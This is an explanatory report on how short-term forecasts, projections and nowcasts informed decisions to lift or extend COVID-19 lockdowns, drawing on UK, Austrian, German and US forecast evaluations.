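# Using short-term forecasts to decide when to lift or extend lockdowns

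## Lockdowns, epidemic growth and the decision to reopen

A lockdown is a set of legal orders that close businesses or schools, or confine people to their homes, to slow an epidemic. Governments around the world imposed lockdowns during the COVID-19 pandemic of 2020 to 2022 and then had to decide when to end them. They had to weigh the risk of a new wave against the income, schooling and freedom that people would lose with each further week of restrictions. Their figures for infections and hospital admissions were incomplete, and many governments also used short-term forecasts, which give the probabilities of different outcomes over roughly the next one to four weeks.

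"Lockdown" has no universal definition, as the World Economic Forum's *WHO officials warn against 'magical thinking' regarding lockdowns* (2020) noted in its account of a briefing by the World Health Organization (WHO). Some countries closed schools and workplaces, while others controlled the virus with workplaces, or even bars and nightclubs, open. Because a lockdown is a bundle of measures, a government can lift them one at a time. Staged relaxation means lifting restrictions in a set order, with a check on the epidemic between steps.

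### Why governments locked down in 2020

Hubei, the Chinese province whose capital is Wuhan, locked down on 23 and 24 January 2020. Italy locked down nationally on 9 March, when it had 7,375 confirmed cases and 366 deaths, and India on 24 March, with 434 confirmed cases. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, attribute much of governments' difficulty to the speed of the epidemic. They estimated that confirmed cases in Europe doubled every three days on average before restrictions. At that rate, doubling the number of hospital beds would delay a shortage by three days. They also estimated that at least nine days passed before the effect of a new measure showed in the case counts. Cases could double three times in those nine days, growing eightfold before a government learned whether its last measure had worked.

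In Britain the argument was about hospital capacity. SPI-M-O, the committee of epidemic modellers that advised the UK government, considered the question on 16 March. Its *Consensus view on behavioural and social interventions* (2020) concluded that isolating the sick and their households and distancing vulnerable people were very unlikely to keep demand for critical care within capacity. The committee was unsure whether adding general social distancing would stop the epidemic growing, but thought that closing schools as well probably would if all the measures stayed in place for long. The government's advisers then still believed that cases were doubling every five or six days. Pellis and colleagues presented the three-day doubling time to the modellers on 20 March, and the prime minister announced the lockdown on 23 March.

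Baroness Hallett, who chairs the country's public inquiry into the pandemic, accepts that ministers had no choice by the time of the first lockdown, but holds that their own earlier inaction was the reason. Her *Module 2 Report* (2025) attributes about 23,000 deaths in England, 48% of those in the first wave, to the last week of delay. This estimate depends on modelling, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the lockdown had come a week sooner. Wood (2021), in *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, asks whether infections were already falling before the lockdown began. If they were, the decline was partly due to milder measures and to voluntary caution, in which people reduce their contacts and spending without a legal order.

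### How fast an epidemic grows

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects. The epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. The generation interval is the time between a person becoming infected and infecting someone else. If someone catches the virus on a Monday and passes it on that Saturday, the interval is five days.

The growth rate, r, is the proportional change in new infections per unit of time. An r of 0.05 per day means roughly 5% more new infections each day. Dividing ln 2 (about 0.69) by r gives the doubling time, which here is about 14 days. When r is negative, dividing ln 2 by its absolute value gives the halving time. Immunity, the protection people gain from an earlier infection or a vaccine, lowers R, the average number of people each infected person infects, because some contacts no longer pass the virus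 on. If each infected person would infect three others in a population without immunity, and a third of the population is immune, R is 2.

R alone does not give the speed of an epidemic. Pellis and colleagues point out that an early estimate of 2.2 went with a doubling time of 7.4 days, but that the same 2.2 fits an epidemic that doubles in three and a half days if the generation interval is shorter. Wallinga and Lipsitch (2006), in *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers*, set out how the quantities fit together. If every generation interval has the same length T, then

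R = e^(rT)

Over T days, the number of new infections grows by a factor of e^(rT). In the same T days, each infected person infects R others, so R = e^(rT).

For COVID-19 in 2020, five days is a fair value for T. *Meta-analysis of the severe acute respiratory syndrome coronavirus 2 serial intervals* pools published estimates of the serial interval, the time between the start of symptoms in one person and in the person they infect, and reports a mean of 4.83 days (95% confidence interval 3.93 to 5.70). The serial interval is closely related to the generation interval but easier to measure, because researchers can observe the start of symptoms more easily than the moment of infection.

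Immunity did little to lower R in the first year of the pandemic. WHO's *Coronavirus disease (COVID-19): Herd immunity, lockdowns and COVID-19* reported that under 10% of people in the populations tested had signs of past infection. Immunity in 10% of the population would lower an R of 3 only to 2.7. R stayed below 1 in the spring of 2020 because people had little contact with each other, and contact could return as soon as the restrictions ended.

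### What the figures show, and when

Infections appear in the data only after a delay. Half of those who develop symptoms do so within about 5.2 days of infection, according to an estimate that Wood cites, and nearly all do so between 2 and 11 days after it. Reporting then takes more time. In South Korea, Shim, Choi and Song (2022), in *Clinical Time Delay Distributions of COVID-19 in 2020–2022*, found a mean of 3.2 days from first symptoms to the report of a case. Among some 128,000 hospital patients in *Ten months of temporal variation in the clinical journey of hospitalised patients*, the median time from symptoms to admission was five days.

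Ward and Johnsen (2021), in *Understanding an evolving pandemic*, found from UK records that the mean time from infection to hospital was 8.0 to 9.7 days, and from infection to death 17.4 to 24.7 days, depending on the phase of the pandemic. Deaths also take time to enter the statistics. In April 2020, about 80% of English deaths reached the national figures within four days, according to *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*.

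Patients who enter hospital today caught the virus eight to ten days ago on average, and a change in the trend takes even longer to detect. The delay differs from patient to patient, so a sudden change in infections is spread over many days of admissions. People under lockdown also keep infecting others in their household for a while. For these reasons, SPI-M-O's *Consensus view* (2020) of 1 April allowed two to three weeks for the measures of 23 March to show fully in intensive-care admissions, and a further week for deaths. Official estimates of R also lagged, reflecting transmission two to three weeks earlier, according to *Chapter 5* of the UK's technical report on the pandemic.

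The same lag hides the first effects of reopening. Pellis and colleagues warn that new infections can build up for several days while detected cases are still falling. A decline in hospital admissions in the week after restrictions are eased is therefore almost no evidence of how the easing has affected transmission.

### A decision that comes round every few weeks

From the start of lockdown in England, *The Health Protection (Coronavirus, Restrictions) (England) Regulations 2020* required the Secretary of State to review the restrictions at least every 21 days and to end any restriction as soon as it was no longer necessary. He could end one and keep the rest, or exempt a single type of business.

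SPI-M-O's advice for the first review, due by 16 April, shows how little the government could know in time. A survey of people's contacts suggested that R had fallen to about 0.6, with a range of 0.3 to 0.9, but the group could not rule out a value above 1. It proposed to judge this from hospital admissions in mid-April. If admissions were still rising, R was probably above 1 and relaxation would speed up the growth. If they had levelled off, R was near 1, and any relaxation that increased contacts would restart exponential growth. The government might be able to relax something without more spread only if admissions were falling, and even then it had little room. The modellers thought that if R was 0.6, reopening schools would almost certainly take it back above 1, while freer use of outdoor spaces would make hardly any difference.

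SPI-M-O also advised that four weeks under a new set of measures would be long enough to see their effect clearly before the next decision. Ministers who changed something at every 21-day review would therefore choose each step before they had clearly seen the effect of the last one. For the staged exit of 2021, *The Health Protection (Coronavirus, Restrictions) (Steps) (England) Regulations 2021* allowed at most 35 days between reviews.

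Hallett criticises all four UK governments for entering the first lockdown without a plan for leaving it. The Cabinet Office later published one, *Our plan to rebuild* (2020), promising to lift restrictions step by step and giving its aims as "saving lives; saving livelihoods".

### Open weeks against closed weeks

A simple calculation can illustrate how much time a mistaken reopening loses. It assumes that every generation interval lasts exactly five days and that R is 1.3 with restrictions lifted and 0.8 with them in force. These numbers do not describe any particular country.

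When R is 1.3 and the generation interval is 5 days, the growth rate is ln 1.3 ÷ 5, or 0.052 per day, and infections double in about 13 days. When R is 0.8, the growth rate is −0.045 per day, and infections halve in about 15.5 days. Daily infections increase 4.3-fold over four weeks of reopening, and bringing them back to the starting level takes about 33 days of lockdown. Each open day therefore takes nearly 1.2 days of lockdown to offset. This ratio depends only on the two values of R, because the generation interval cancels out.

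Real generation intervals vary. Wallinga and Lipsitch show that, for a given R and mean interval, this variation makes an epidemic grow faster when R is above 1 and shrink more slowly when R is below 1. In the simplest textbook model, where infected people recover at a constant rate, the intervals vary widely and the formula becomes R = 1 + rT. With this formula, the same four weeks take 42 days to undo.

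| | Every interval exactly 5 days | Widely varying intervals, mean 5 days |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time at R = 1.3 | 13.2 days | 11.6 days |
| Halving time at R = 0.8 | 15.5 days | 17.3 days |
| Growth in daily infections over four weeks at 1.3 | 4.3-fold | 5.4-fold |
| Time at 0.8 to return to the starting level | 33 days | 42 days |

Locking down again returns the daily count to its earlier level but doesn't reverse the infections that occurred in the meantime. Starting from 1,000 infections a day and assuming a fixed generation interval, the 61 days of opening and closing produce about 139,000 infections. Had R stayed at 0.8 throughout, there would have been about 21,000, and the daily count would have ended below 70. Reporting delays add to the problem, because at an R of 1.3, infections double in the roughly two weeks before the change appears in the figures.

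The example holds R constant within each period, but in a real epidemic R varies. Immunity from infection gradually lowers it as a wave proceeds. Behaviour also changes it, as people become more careful when hospitals fill and relax when the news improves. In its *Consensus view on the potential relaxing of social distancing measures* (2020), SPI-M-O judged that people's adherence probably mattered more than the exact policies in keeping R below 1. However, the group left changes in adherence out of its models because it had no way to forecast them. It also warned that local outbreaks can occur even when the national R is below 1.

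### Lifting too early and lifting too late

Lifting restrictions too early can cause additional infections even if R never exceeds 1. Ziauddeen, Subramaniam and Gurdasani (2021), in *Modelling the impact of lockdown-easing measures on cumulative COVID-19 cases and deaths*, estimated that R in England was about 0.75 when easing began on 13 May 2020. They projected that, over the 90 days from 1 June, a rise in R to just 0.80 would add about 26,000 cases and 257 deaths compared with no change. The scenario with the largest increases in R that still kept it at or below 1 added about 421,000 cases and 3,174 deaths. Actual deaths were closest to those projected in an intermediate scenario, with R at 0.85 from 1 June and 0.9 from 4 July. Small changes in R had such large effects because England began easing while infections were still common, whereas Germany, Denmark, Italy and Spain had waited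 for much lower levels.

This error first harms those who catch the virus, especially the old and the already ill. If restrictions have to return, it harms everyone else too. Hallett gives the example of Northern Ireland in autumn 2020, where restrictions lapsed for one week before ministers reimposed them for two. The lapse was associated with a 25% rise in cases, but this doesn't show that it caused the rise, and given the delays described above, much of any effect would have appeared only after the week was over.

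When a lockdown is lifted too late, workers and owners in closed businesses lose income and children lose schooling. Hallett also lists late diagnosis and treatment of other diseases, damage to mental health and greater inequality among the harms. CRAE's *Children in the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report*, a briefing by a children's rights group, summarises the inquiry's finding on children as "profound and avoidable indirect harms". In Hallett's account, vulnerable and disadvantaged people were the most likely to die of the virus and also suffered most from the restrictions.

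Reopening too early is easier to detect than extending a lockdown too long, because hospital admissions reveal it within weeks. When a lockdown lasts a month longer than necessary, low admissions look like success, and nobody can observe the epidemic that would have followed an earlier reopening.

Epidemic models cover only the burden of disease, and *Chapter 5* states explicitly that they cannot balance it against economic and social harm. A government deciding whether to reopen needs to know what will happen if it lifts restrictions or keeps them, what harm each outcome would do and to whom, and how to choose while it is unsure of the outcomes and the harm.

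## What a short-term forecast says, and what it leaves out

Ministers who asked how many patients to expect could receive a nowcast, a forecast, a projection or a worst-case scenario. These figures rest on different assumptions, and only some are relevant to deciding whether to lift or extend restrictions.

### Four statements about hospital admissions

Suppose hospitals have so far reported 550 admissions for the past week, and a minister asks about next week. The replies below use invented numbers.

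| Kind of statement | What it gives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nowcast | The present state, corrected for late reports | About 1,000 people entered hospital in the past week |
| Short-term forecast | The probabilities of what will happen | Next week there will be about 1,230 admissions, with a 95% chance of between 1,070 and 1,420 |
| Projection | What would happen if stated assumptions held | If contacts stay as they are, there will be about 1,230 admissions next week and 2,320 in the week four weeks from now |
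| Worst-case scenario | A bad but plausible course, for planning | Hospitals should prepare for 2,000 admissions next week |

The gap between 550 and 1,000 is realistic. *Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany* (Wolffram, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) compared eight nowcasting methods on German data. Germany dated each hospital patient by the day a health authority registered the positive test, so the count for a given day kept rising as more of those people entered hospital. The same-day count was only 50–60% of the final count, and the count two weeks later was about 85%.

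In autumn 2021, Germany tied its restrictions to thresholds of 3, 6 and 9 hospitalisations per 100,000 people in seven days. It applied them to the same-day figure, without correcting for hospitalisations reported later. That figure included over 75% of the final count in Bremen but less than half in Saxony, so a published value of 3 corresponded to a final value below 4 in Bremen and above 6 in Saxony.

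*Scenario design for infectious disease projections* (Runge, Shea and colleagues, 2024) defines a forecast as an unconditional prediction and a projection as a conditional one. A forecaster who doesn't know whether schools will reopen has to account for that uncertainty in the probabilities. A modeller making a projection assumes, say, that schools stay closed and works out what follows, usually without estimating how likely the assumption is. Forecasts and projections can differ greatly four weeks ahead, but they hardly differ for next week's hospital admissions, because most of those patients have already caught the virus.

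British ministers mostly saw projections. From late August 2020, weekly projections reaching four to six weeks ahead replaced SPI-M-O's short-term forecasts. In *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions*, Manley, Bayley and colleagues (2024) explain that the modelling teams had to assume nothing would change except the population's immunity, although they could include known events such as school terms. They note that the projections were not originally meant to be scored as forecasts.

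Governments use a "reasonable worst case" to plan hospital beds and staffing. Azra Ghani, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, told the Science Media Centre that such scenarios need assumptions about future transmission that are hard to get right, and that recent trends mattered more. The slides from the British government's briefing of 31 October 2020, reproduced by American Rhetoric, included long-range scenarios of winter deaths and six-week projections of hospital admissions. The winter chart carried a warning in capitals that the curves were scenarios and "not predictions or forecasts".

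### How a forecast is made

The forecast in the table starts with a correction for late reports. If 55% of admissions have normally been reported by this point, 550 reported admissions imply a total of 1,000.

Next, the forecaster fits a model by finding the values of its unknowns that best reproduce the recent data. Here the only unknown is the daily growth rate. The best value is 0.03, but anything from 0.01 to 0.05 fits reasonably well. A computer then draws several hundred growth rates from this range, choosing better-fitting values more often, and simulates the epidemic's future course with each. The middle 95% of the results form the prediction interval.

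At a growth rate of 0.03 per day, weekly admissions rise from 1,000 to 1,234 after one week and 2,316 after four. The interval is 1,073 to 1,419 after one week and 1,323 to 4,055 after four. Its upper end grows from 1.3 times its lower end to three times because a small error in the growth rate compounds every day.

A 95% prediction interval should contain the later observation 95% of the time. The interval in this example would probably contain it less often, because it accounts only for uncertainty about the current growth rate. It leaves out error in the starting estimate of 1,000, chance variation in admissions, and any change in the growth rate next week. Nowcasts only estimate the present, yet their intervals also tend to be too narrow, as they were for almost all the methods that Wolffram and colleagues compared.

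### Extrapolating the trend

Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2020), in *Short-term forecasting of the Coronavirus Pandemic*, forecast cases and deaths by extending the recent trend, without assuming anything about how the virus spreads or whether restrictions work. The three are Oxford economists who designed their methods for data whose behaviour can shift suddenly.

The forecasters take the logarithm of the cumulative count and divide the series into overlapping windows. In each window, an algorithm tests for a bend in the trend at every date and keeps only the few that the data support. Averaging across the windows gives a flexible trend. A routine that averages three simple time-series models then extends the trend and the leftover day-to-day variation separately, and the forecast combines the two. In the growth phase, the forecasters ran the routine on both the trend and its daily changes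 and averaged the results, because using the changes alone produced forecasts that climbed too steeply.

They also repeated each forecast without the last one, two or three days of data. When the average of these runs differed from the main forecast, the trend might have changed recently.

A statistical forecast using data up to 16 March 2020 predicted that the UK would reach 10,000 confirmed cases around 25 or 26 March. The count was 9,529 on the 25th and 11,658 a day later. The forecasters then compared 104 of their weekly forecasts of deaths, for several countries, with those from Imperial College's epidemiological models. For the week ending 11 April, their average error was 661 deaths and Imperial's was 1,912. In the following two weeks, as daily deaths began to fall in most countries, the errors were practically equal. The statistical method's advantage came early, when the epidemiological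 models were forecasting far too many deaths.

Both groups were overconfident in their forecasts. Oxford's intervals were meant to contain 80% of the outcomes but contained 60%, and Imperial's were meant to contain 95% but contained 65%.

Extrapolations of this kind are bound to fail when policy changes. The Economics Observatory, a website on which economists answer policy questions, considers this failure useful because the gap between the forecast and the outcome gives a benchmark for judging an intervention. But the gap also includes the effects of any voluntary caution or change in testing that came at the same time. A more basic limit for a government considering reopening is that an extrapolated trend does not explicitly represent school or shop closures, so it cannot be used to simulate lifting them.

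### Modelling transmission

In a mechanistic model, the modeller specifies how people infect each other. In *Predictions of COVID-19 dynamics in the UK* (2021), Keeling, Hill and colleagues describe the model that their group at the University of Warwick used in April 2020. The model classes people as susceptible, infected but not yet infectious, infectious, or no longer infectious. It also divides them into five-year age bands and uses survey data on how often people of different ages meet at home, at school, at work and elsewhere. To represent the lockdown, the group reduced contacts outside the home and increased those within it.

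The researchers fitted the model separately to ten regions of the UK, using hospital admissions, occupied hospital beds, occupied intensive-care beds and deaths. They ran a computer search of 500,000 steps, discarded the first half, and drew 2,500 plausible sets of parameter values from the rest. From these they ran 200 simulations with the lockdown in force and 200 in which it had never happened. The shaded ranges on their charts show only uncertainty about the parameters. The researchers warn that adding chance variation would make the ranges much wider.

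The exit analysis relaxed distancing for everyone on 7 May 2020, with remaining compliance set at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. At level 0 all distancing ended that day, and at level 1 the lockdown continued. Any remaining distancing ended at the end of 2020.

After a large relaxation, projected daily deaths peaked at over 4,000 in late June, and patients needed almost 10,000 intensive care beds. Smaller relaxations kept hospitals within capacity in 2020, but a large wave followed in 2021. Keeping the full lockdown until January 2021 and then dropping all controls led to about 198,000 deaths by the start of 2022, only slightly fewer than the 201,000 projected without any controls. Level 0.5 had the fewest deaths of the five scenarios, about 152,000.

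Taken as a forecast, this result would support partial reopening in May. But it depends on the assumption that no vaccine would arrive. Keeling and colleagues point out that, with a vaccine on the way, the best course might be to extend the lockdown until mass vaccination. Britain began vaccinating in December 2020.

They could estimate compliance with the existing rules from the data, but were just as open about having little idea whether people would stay wary after the rules ended or make up for lost time by socialising more. They assumed that contacts would return to their pre-pandemic pattern once controls were gone.

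The projection of about 39,000 deaths in the first wave (range 36,000 to 42,000) came close to the 41,265 recorded by 1 August. This supports the model's account of an epidemic already under lockdown, but it does not test the exit scenarios, because Britain neither dropped all distancing on 7 May nor held it at a fixed level until the end of the year.

### The Austrian forecast consortium

Austria chose to publish only short-term forecasts. In mid-March 2020 its government asked three modelling teams for a joint weekly forecast. *Supporting COVID-19 policy-making with a predictive epidemiological multi-model warning system* (Bicher, Zuba and colleagues, 2022) reports on 72 of these forecasts. They bore directly on lockdowns because, from the summer of 2020, Austrian law allowed stay-at-home orders only if health services were in danger of running out of capacity. An official commission judged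 that intensive care could cope with COVID-19 patients in up to 33% of its beds, and the teams had to forecast how likely the country was to exceed that limit.

The teams worked from the same data with very different models:

- The Medical University of Vienna and the Complexity Science Hub used a compact set of equations. These separate measures that reduce everyone's contacts from measures, such as contact tracing, that isolate infected people sooner.
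- The Vienna University of Technology and the company dwh simulated every inhabitant of Austria as an individual who meets others at home, school, work and leisure.
- The Austrian National Public Health Institute extended the trend in reported infections, allowing for weekdays, season, immunity, imported cases and restrictions.

The consortium averaged the three results into one forecast of cases for the next 8 to 14 days. From this it calculated how many ordinary and intensive-care beds COVID-19 patients would occupy over 21 days, nationally and in each of the nine federal states. In the calculation, a share of cases enter hospital after a delay and stay, on average, about 13 days in intensive care and 11 on ordinary wards. Hospital managers also received upper bounds, so they could decide how many beds to reserve for a given level of risk.

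The 68% and 95% intervals came from the size of the consortium's own past errors. Before October 2020 they had come from the compact equation model alone, according to *Supporting COVID-19 Policy-Making with a Predictive Epidemiological Multi-Model Warning System* (Bicher, Zuba and colleagues, 2020). Past errors are a fair guide to uncertainty, but they widen an interval only after a bad miss. After the consortium badly underestimated cases for the week to 25 October 2020, its intervals grew sharply.

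The median error of the case forecasts was about 5%. Weighting the models by their recent accuracy only reduced it from 5.21%, for a plain average, to 4.98%. The models' forecasts tended to be closer to each other than to the data, so when one was wrong the others usually were too, and no average could correct the shared error.

The forecast error varied widely from week to week. It was 1.2% in one week of January 2021, when restrictions were constant, 6.6% in early February, after a lockdown had ended, and 30% in September 2020, as the second wave built up. The models predicted turning points when they included the cause, such as a lockdown or the more transmissible Alpha variant. They missed the peak of the third wave in spring 2021, which the consortium attributes mostly to seasonal effects.

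On 30 October 2020 the consortium forecast that the number of COVID-19 patients in intensive care would rise within 15 days from 263 to 681, or 34% of all intensive-care beds. The health minister cited the forecast when he called for a second lockdown. There were 585 such patients on 14 November, and the number peaked at 709 on 25 November. The forecast was too high for its date but correctly predicted a dangerous rise. The lockdown, which began in early November, can explain only part of the shortfall, because many of the patients in intensive care on the 14th had caught the virus before the lockdown started.

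Bicher and colleagues refused to publish long-range scenarios, which this report calls projections, partly because errors in an epidemic model multiply, so accurate forecasts are usually possible only for several days. They also see no meaningful way to assign a probability to a scenario that spans several weeks or months, and they found it hard to explain to non-experts how a forecast differs from a what-if calculation. In spring 2020, the Austrian chancellor said publicly that soon everyone would know someone who had died of COVID-19, based on an outside group's worst-case scenario of 100,000 deaths, or 1.1% of the population.

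Short-term forecasts are arguably most useful for monitoring. An accurate forecast indicates the epidemic is continuing as expected, and a large miss means something has changed and needs explaining. In August 2020, cases repeatedly exceeded the forecasts. Contact tracing pointed to travellers from south-eastern Europe, and the government tightened border rules at the end of the month.

This is a good case for short-term forecasts, but a weaker case against projections. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* reports that the hub's scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average, until unexpected variants made their assumptions wrong. Austrian policy-makers also often asked the consortium what would happen if they introduced a particular measure, a question only a projection can answer.

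### Forecasting beyond the end of a lockdown

A trend recorded during a lockdown reflects the contacts people had under lockdown. To predict what happens after the lockdown ends, a modeller has to assume how many contacts people will then have, and the result is very sensitive to that assumption.

Suppose that there are 1,000 new infections a day, that R is 0.8, and that the generation interval is exactly five days. If R rises in proportion to contacts, three assumptions about reopening give these results:

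| Change in contacts after reopening | R | New infections a day after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 290 |
| 25% more | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| 50% more | 1.2 | 2,780 |

The last result is almost ten times the first, yet all three fit the data available on the day of the decision equally well.

SPI-M-O (2021) issued projections on 26 May, nine days after England took the third step of its staged relaxation. The data could not yet fully reflect the two to three weeks before 24 May, so the committee told readers to treat the curves as what might have happened without the recent relaxations across the UK. Ministers most need projections when they are introducing or relaxing major restrictions, but SPI-M-O (2021) warned in a note to its 12 October projections that they are particularly uncertain at those times.

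A forecaster could avoid assuming a single policy by assigning a probability to each possible one. Runge and colleagues show that a well-chosen set of scenarios, each weighted by its likelihood, can be combined into a proper forecast. Such a forecast is useful to a hospital manager, who has to prepare for whatever the government does, but it is little use to the minister, because it averages over the decision the minister has to make. The minister needs separate projections for lifting restrictions and for keeping them, and each should show a range of possible behaviour.

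Some modellers try to calculate behaviour instead of assuming it. *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model* (Hong, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which people keep more distance when infections are high and relax when infections fall. The researchers estimated the strength of this response from hospital data for four US states in the first year of the pandemic, then compared the model's forecasts with and without it. In Texas, Arizona and California, including the response reduced the typical error by 34–56% at 60 days and 31–50% at 90 days. It did not meaningfully improve the forecasts for Colorado, where the seasons alone produced a later wave in the model.

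The comparison sets a low bar, since people in the simpler model never react to the epidemic. The estimates were also unstable. With 90 days of data, California's pattern of incentives implied a single large wave, but with 120 days it implied a series of shrinking waves. The model also doesn't represent government orders separately from people's own caution, so it cannot show what lifting an order would do. Better data on behaviour would help. *Redefining pandemic preparedness* (Nunes, Thommes and colleagues, 2024) summarises a 2023 workshop at which modellers from several countries identified the lack of real-time behavioural data as a gap.

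### When a forecast changes the outcome

A published forecast can change how people behave. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this makes accurate public forecasts of the economy impossible in general. *Performative Prediction (2023)* recounts the 1954 reply by Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon that a forecaster can, in principle, find a prediction that equals the outcome it causes.

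Suppose that 2,000 people would enter hospital next month if nobody published a forecast, and that for every 100 admissions in a published forecast, people become careful enough to prevent 50. If the published forecast is 2,000, people prevent 1,000 admissions, and the forecast is double the actual number. If it is 1,333, they prevent about 667, and the forecast is correct.

If people respond gradually to a forecast, the forecaster can account for their response and still publish a correct one. If a government acts only above a threshold, there may be no correct forecast. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) show this with a simplified COVID-19 example in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. The forecaster publishes the probability of many infections. If it is above one half, the government orders social distancing and there are few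 infections, so the forecast was too high. If it is one half or less, the government does nothing and there are many infections, so the forecast was too low.

A forecaster can publish a separate forecast for each policy, predicting many infections without distancing and few with it. If the government reads both and orders distancing, both forecasts remain true. In general, this works only if the forecasts affect infections solely through the condition they specify, here the government's policy. That is doubtful in a real epidemic, because people who see an alarming curve may stay at home whatever the government decides. A projection for reopening therefore has to specify people's contacts as well as the rules.

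Accuracy alone can also mislead when policy responds to the epidemic. If a government keeps adjusting restrictions to hold admissions near 1,000 a week, a constant forecast of 1,000 will be right on average but won't explain why admissions vary from week to week. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events (2025)* proves more generally that predictions can influence outcomes, match them perfectly on average, and still explain none of their variation.

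What counts as a correct forecast therefore depends on how far ahead it looks. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* covers only short horizons, over which policy changes not yet known should have little effect on the outcome. At these horizons, forecasters can check whether their 95% intervals contain 95% of the observations. A longer-term projection is correct if it gives the right probabilities under the policy and contacts it assumes. Only the projection for the policy the government chose can be checked against data, and only if people behaved roughly as assumed.

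If a projection holds only while behaviour stays the same, a modeller could blame any failure on a change in behaviour. Modellers can avoid this by stating the assumed level of contacts in advance, so that surveys can later show whether the assumption held.

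## How far ahead the forecasts were right

A forecast hub collects forecasts from independent teams in a single format so that researchers can compare them with each other and with what happened. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub began in April 2020 as a partnership between the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts. By May 2022 it held over 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. Teams had to submit each forecast before anyone knew the outcome, which is a harder test than fitting a model to a past wave.

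Most of what is known about the accuracy of these forecasts comes from four evaluations. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored the US hub's forecasts of deaths, and *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) scored its forecasts of cases. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, 2023) evaluated a similar hub for Europe. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* is smaller, but its scoring rules were published before the first forecast came in.

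| Evaluation | Weekly figure | Places | Period | Compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramer and colleagues | Deaths | US as a whole, 50 states, 4 other jurisdictions | 79 weeks, April 2020 to October 2021 | 28 models |
| Lopez and colleagues | Cases | US as a whole, states, territories, 3,143 counties | 73 weeks, July 2020 to December 2021 | 26 models |
| Sherratt and colleagues | Cases and deaths | 32 European countries | 52 weeks, March 2021 to March 2022 | 29 models |
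| German-Polish study | Cases and deaths | Germany and Poland | 10 weeks, October to December 2020 | 13 teams |

### Scoring a forecast

The simplest check is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the prediction interval. But coverage alone is a poor guide, because a forecaster can always reach 95% by making the interval too wide to be useful.

The evaluations rely mainly on the weighted interval score, which penalises both wide intervals and misses, so lower scores are better. Suppose a forecast gives a 95% interval of 1,070 to 1,420 hospital admissions. If the outcome falls inside, the interval's score is its width, 350. If 1,500 people are admitted, the outcome is 80 above the upper end, and the score rises by 40 times that miss, to 3,550. (The 40 is 2 divided by 0.05, because a 95% interval should miss 5% of outcomes.) A wider interval of 900 to 1,700 would score 800 in either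 case. The full score is a weighted average over several intervals and the error of the central forecast. Forecasters get their best score on average by stating what they believe.

The hubs compared each model's score with that of a naive baseline, which assumes that every coming week will bring as many cases or deaths as the most recent week, with an interval based on past week-to-week changes. A model's relative score is its score divided by the baseline's, and a value above 1 means the model did worse than the baseline.

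### From one week to four

In the US death forecasts, an ensemble that combined all the eligible models had 39% less error than the baseline (a relative score of 0.61). Its 95% intervals contained 90% of the outcomes. Eighteen of the 28 models, including the ensemble, beat the baseline. Three models had 95% intervals that contained only about a third of the outcomes.

Forecasts for four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts for one week ahead. The baseline worsened faster, with its average score roughly doubling from 35.8 to 70.1, while the lowest average score of any model rose from 24.9 to 39.9. A four-week death forecast was therefore much less accurate than a one-week forecast, but it was a bigger improvement on having no model. Two teams also forecast deaths 20 weeks ahead in every state, with three to four times the error of their one-week forecasts, mostly because the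 longer forecasts failed to allow for new rises.

Case forecasts lost their value sooner than death forecasts. In Europe, the ensemble's typical relative score for cases went from 0.62 at one week to 0.90 at four, when the ensemble was hardly better than assuming no change. For deaths, the score went only from 0.69 to 0.76. The ensemble's intervals for cases had about the right coverage at one week but were increasingly too narrow at longer horizons, while its 95% intervals for deaths had about the right coverage at all four horizons. Sherratt and colleagues advise users to put more weight on death forecasts than on case forecasts beyond two weeks.

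The German-Polish ensemble shows the same difference within a single autumn. These are its scores divided by the baseline's:

| | One week ahead | Two weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Cases, Germany | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Cases, Poland | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Deaths, Germany | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Deaths, Poland | 0.54 | 0.55 |

For German cases two weeks ahead, the ensemble's central forecast was off by 37,620 cases on average, while a baseline that assumed no change was off by 32,690. The baseline did better partly by luck, because German cases were flat for about half of the ten weeks. It was poorly suited to German deaths, which climbed steadily.

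In the US, only seven of 22 teams beat the baseline for state-level cases. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models*, which measures the percentage error of the central forecasts, finds that about two-thirds of the case models did no better than assuming cases would stay constant. It questions whether a health agency should publish such forecasts on its official pages. The CDC had already stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021. In most places, the reported number of cases fell outside the 95% intervals of the last set it posted, at every horizon.

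### Why deaths were easier to forecast

People who die of COVID-19 have usually been counted as cases some time before. Modellers can therefore use recent cases to help forecast deaths, but they have no equally good early signal for cases. The time from infection to death also varies a lot between patients, so a sharp jump in infections becomes a slower, smoother rise in deaths. Death counts needed fewer corrections too, while case counts depended on who could get a test. Poland changed its testing criteria twice in the autumn of 2020, and on 24 November it added 22,000 cases from earlier weeks to its records.

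When German case numbers levelled off in November 2020, several models forecast that deaths would level off too. But infections were still rising among the oldest people, and deaths kept rising. Most of the models did not account for age.

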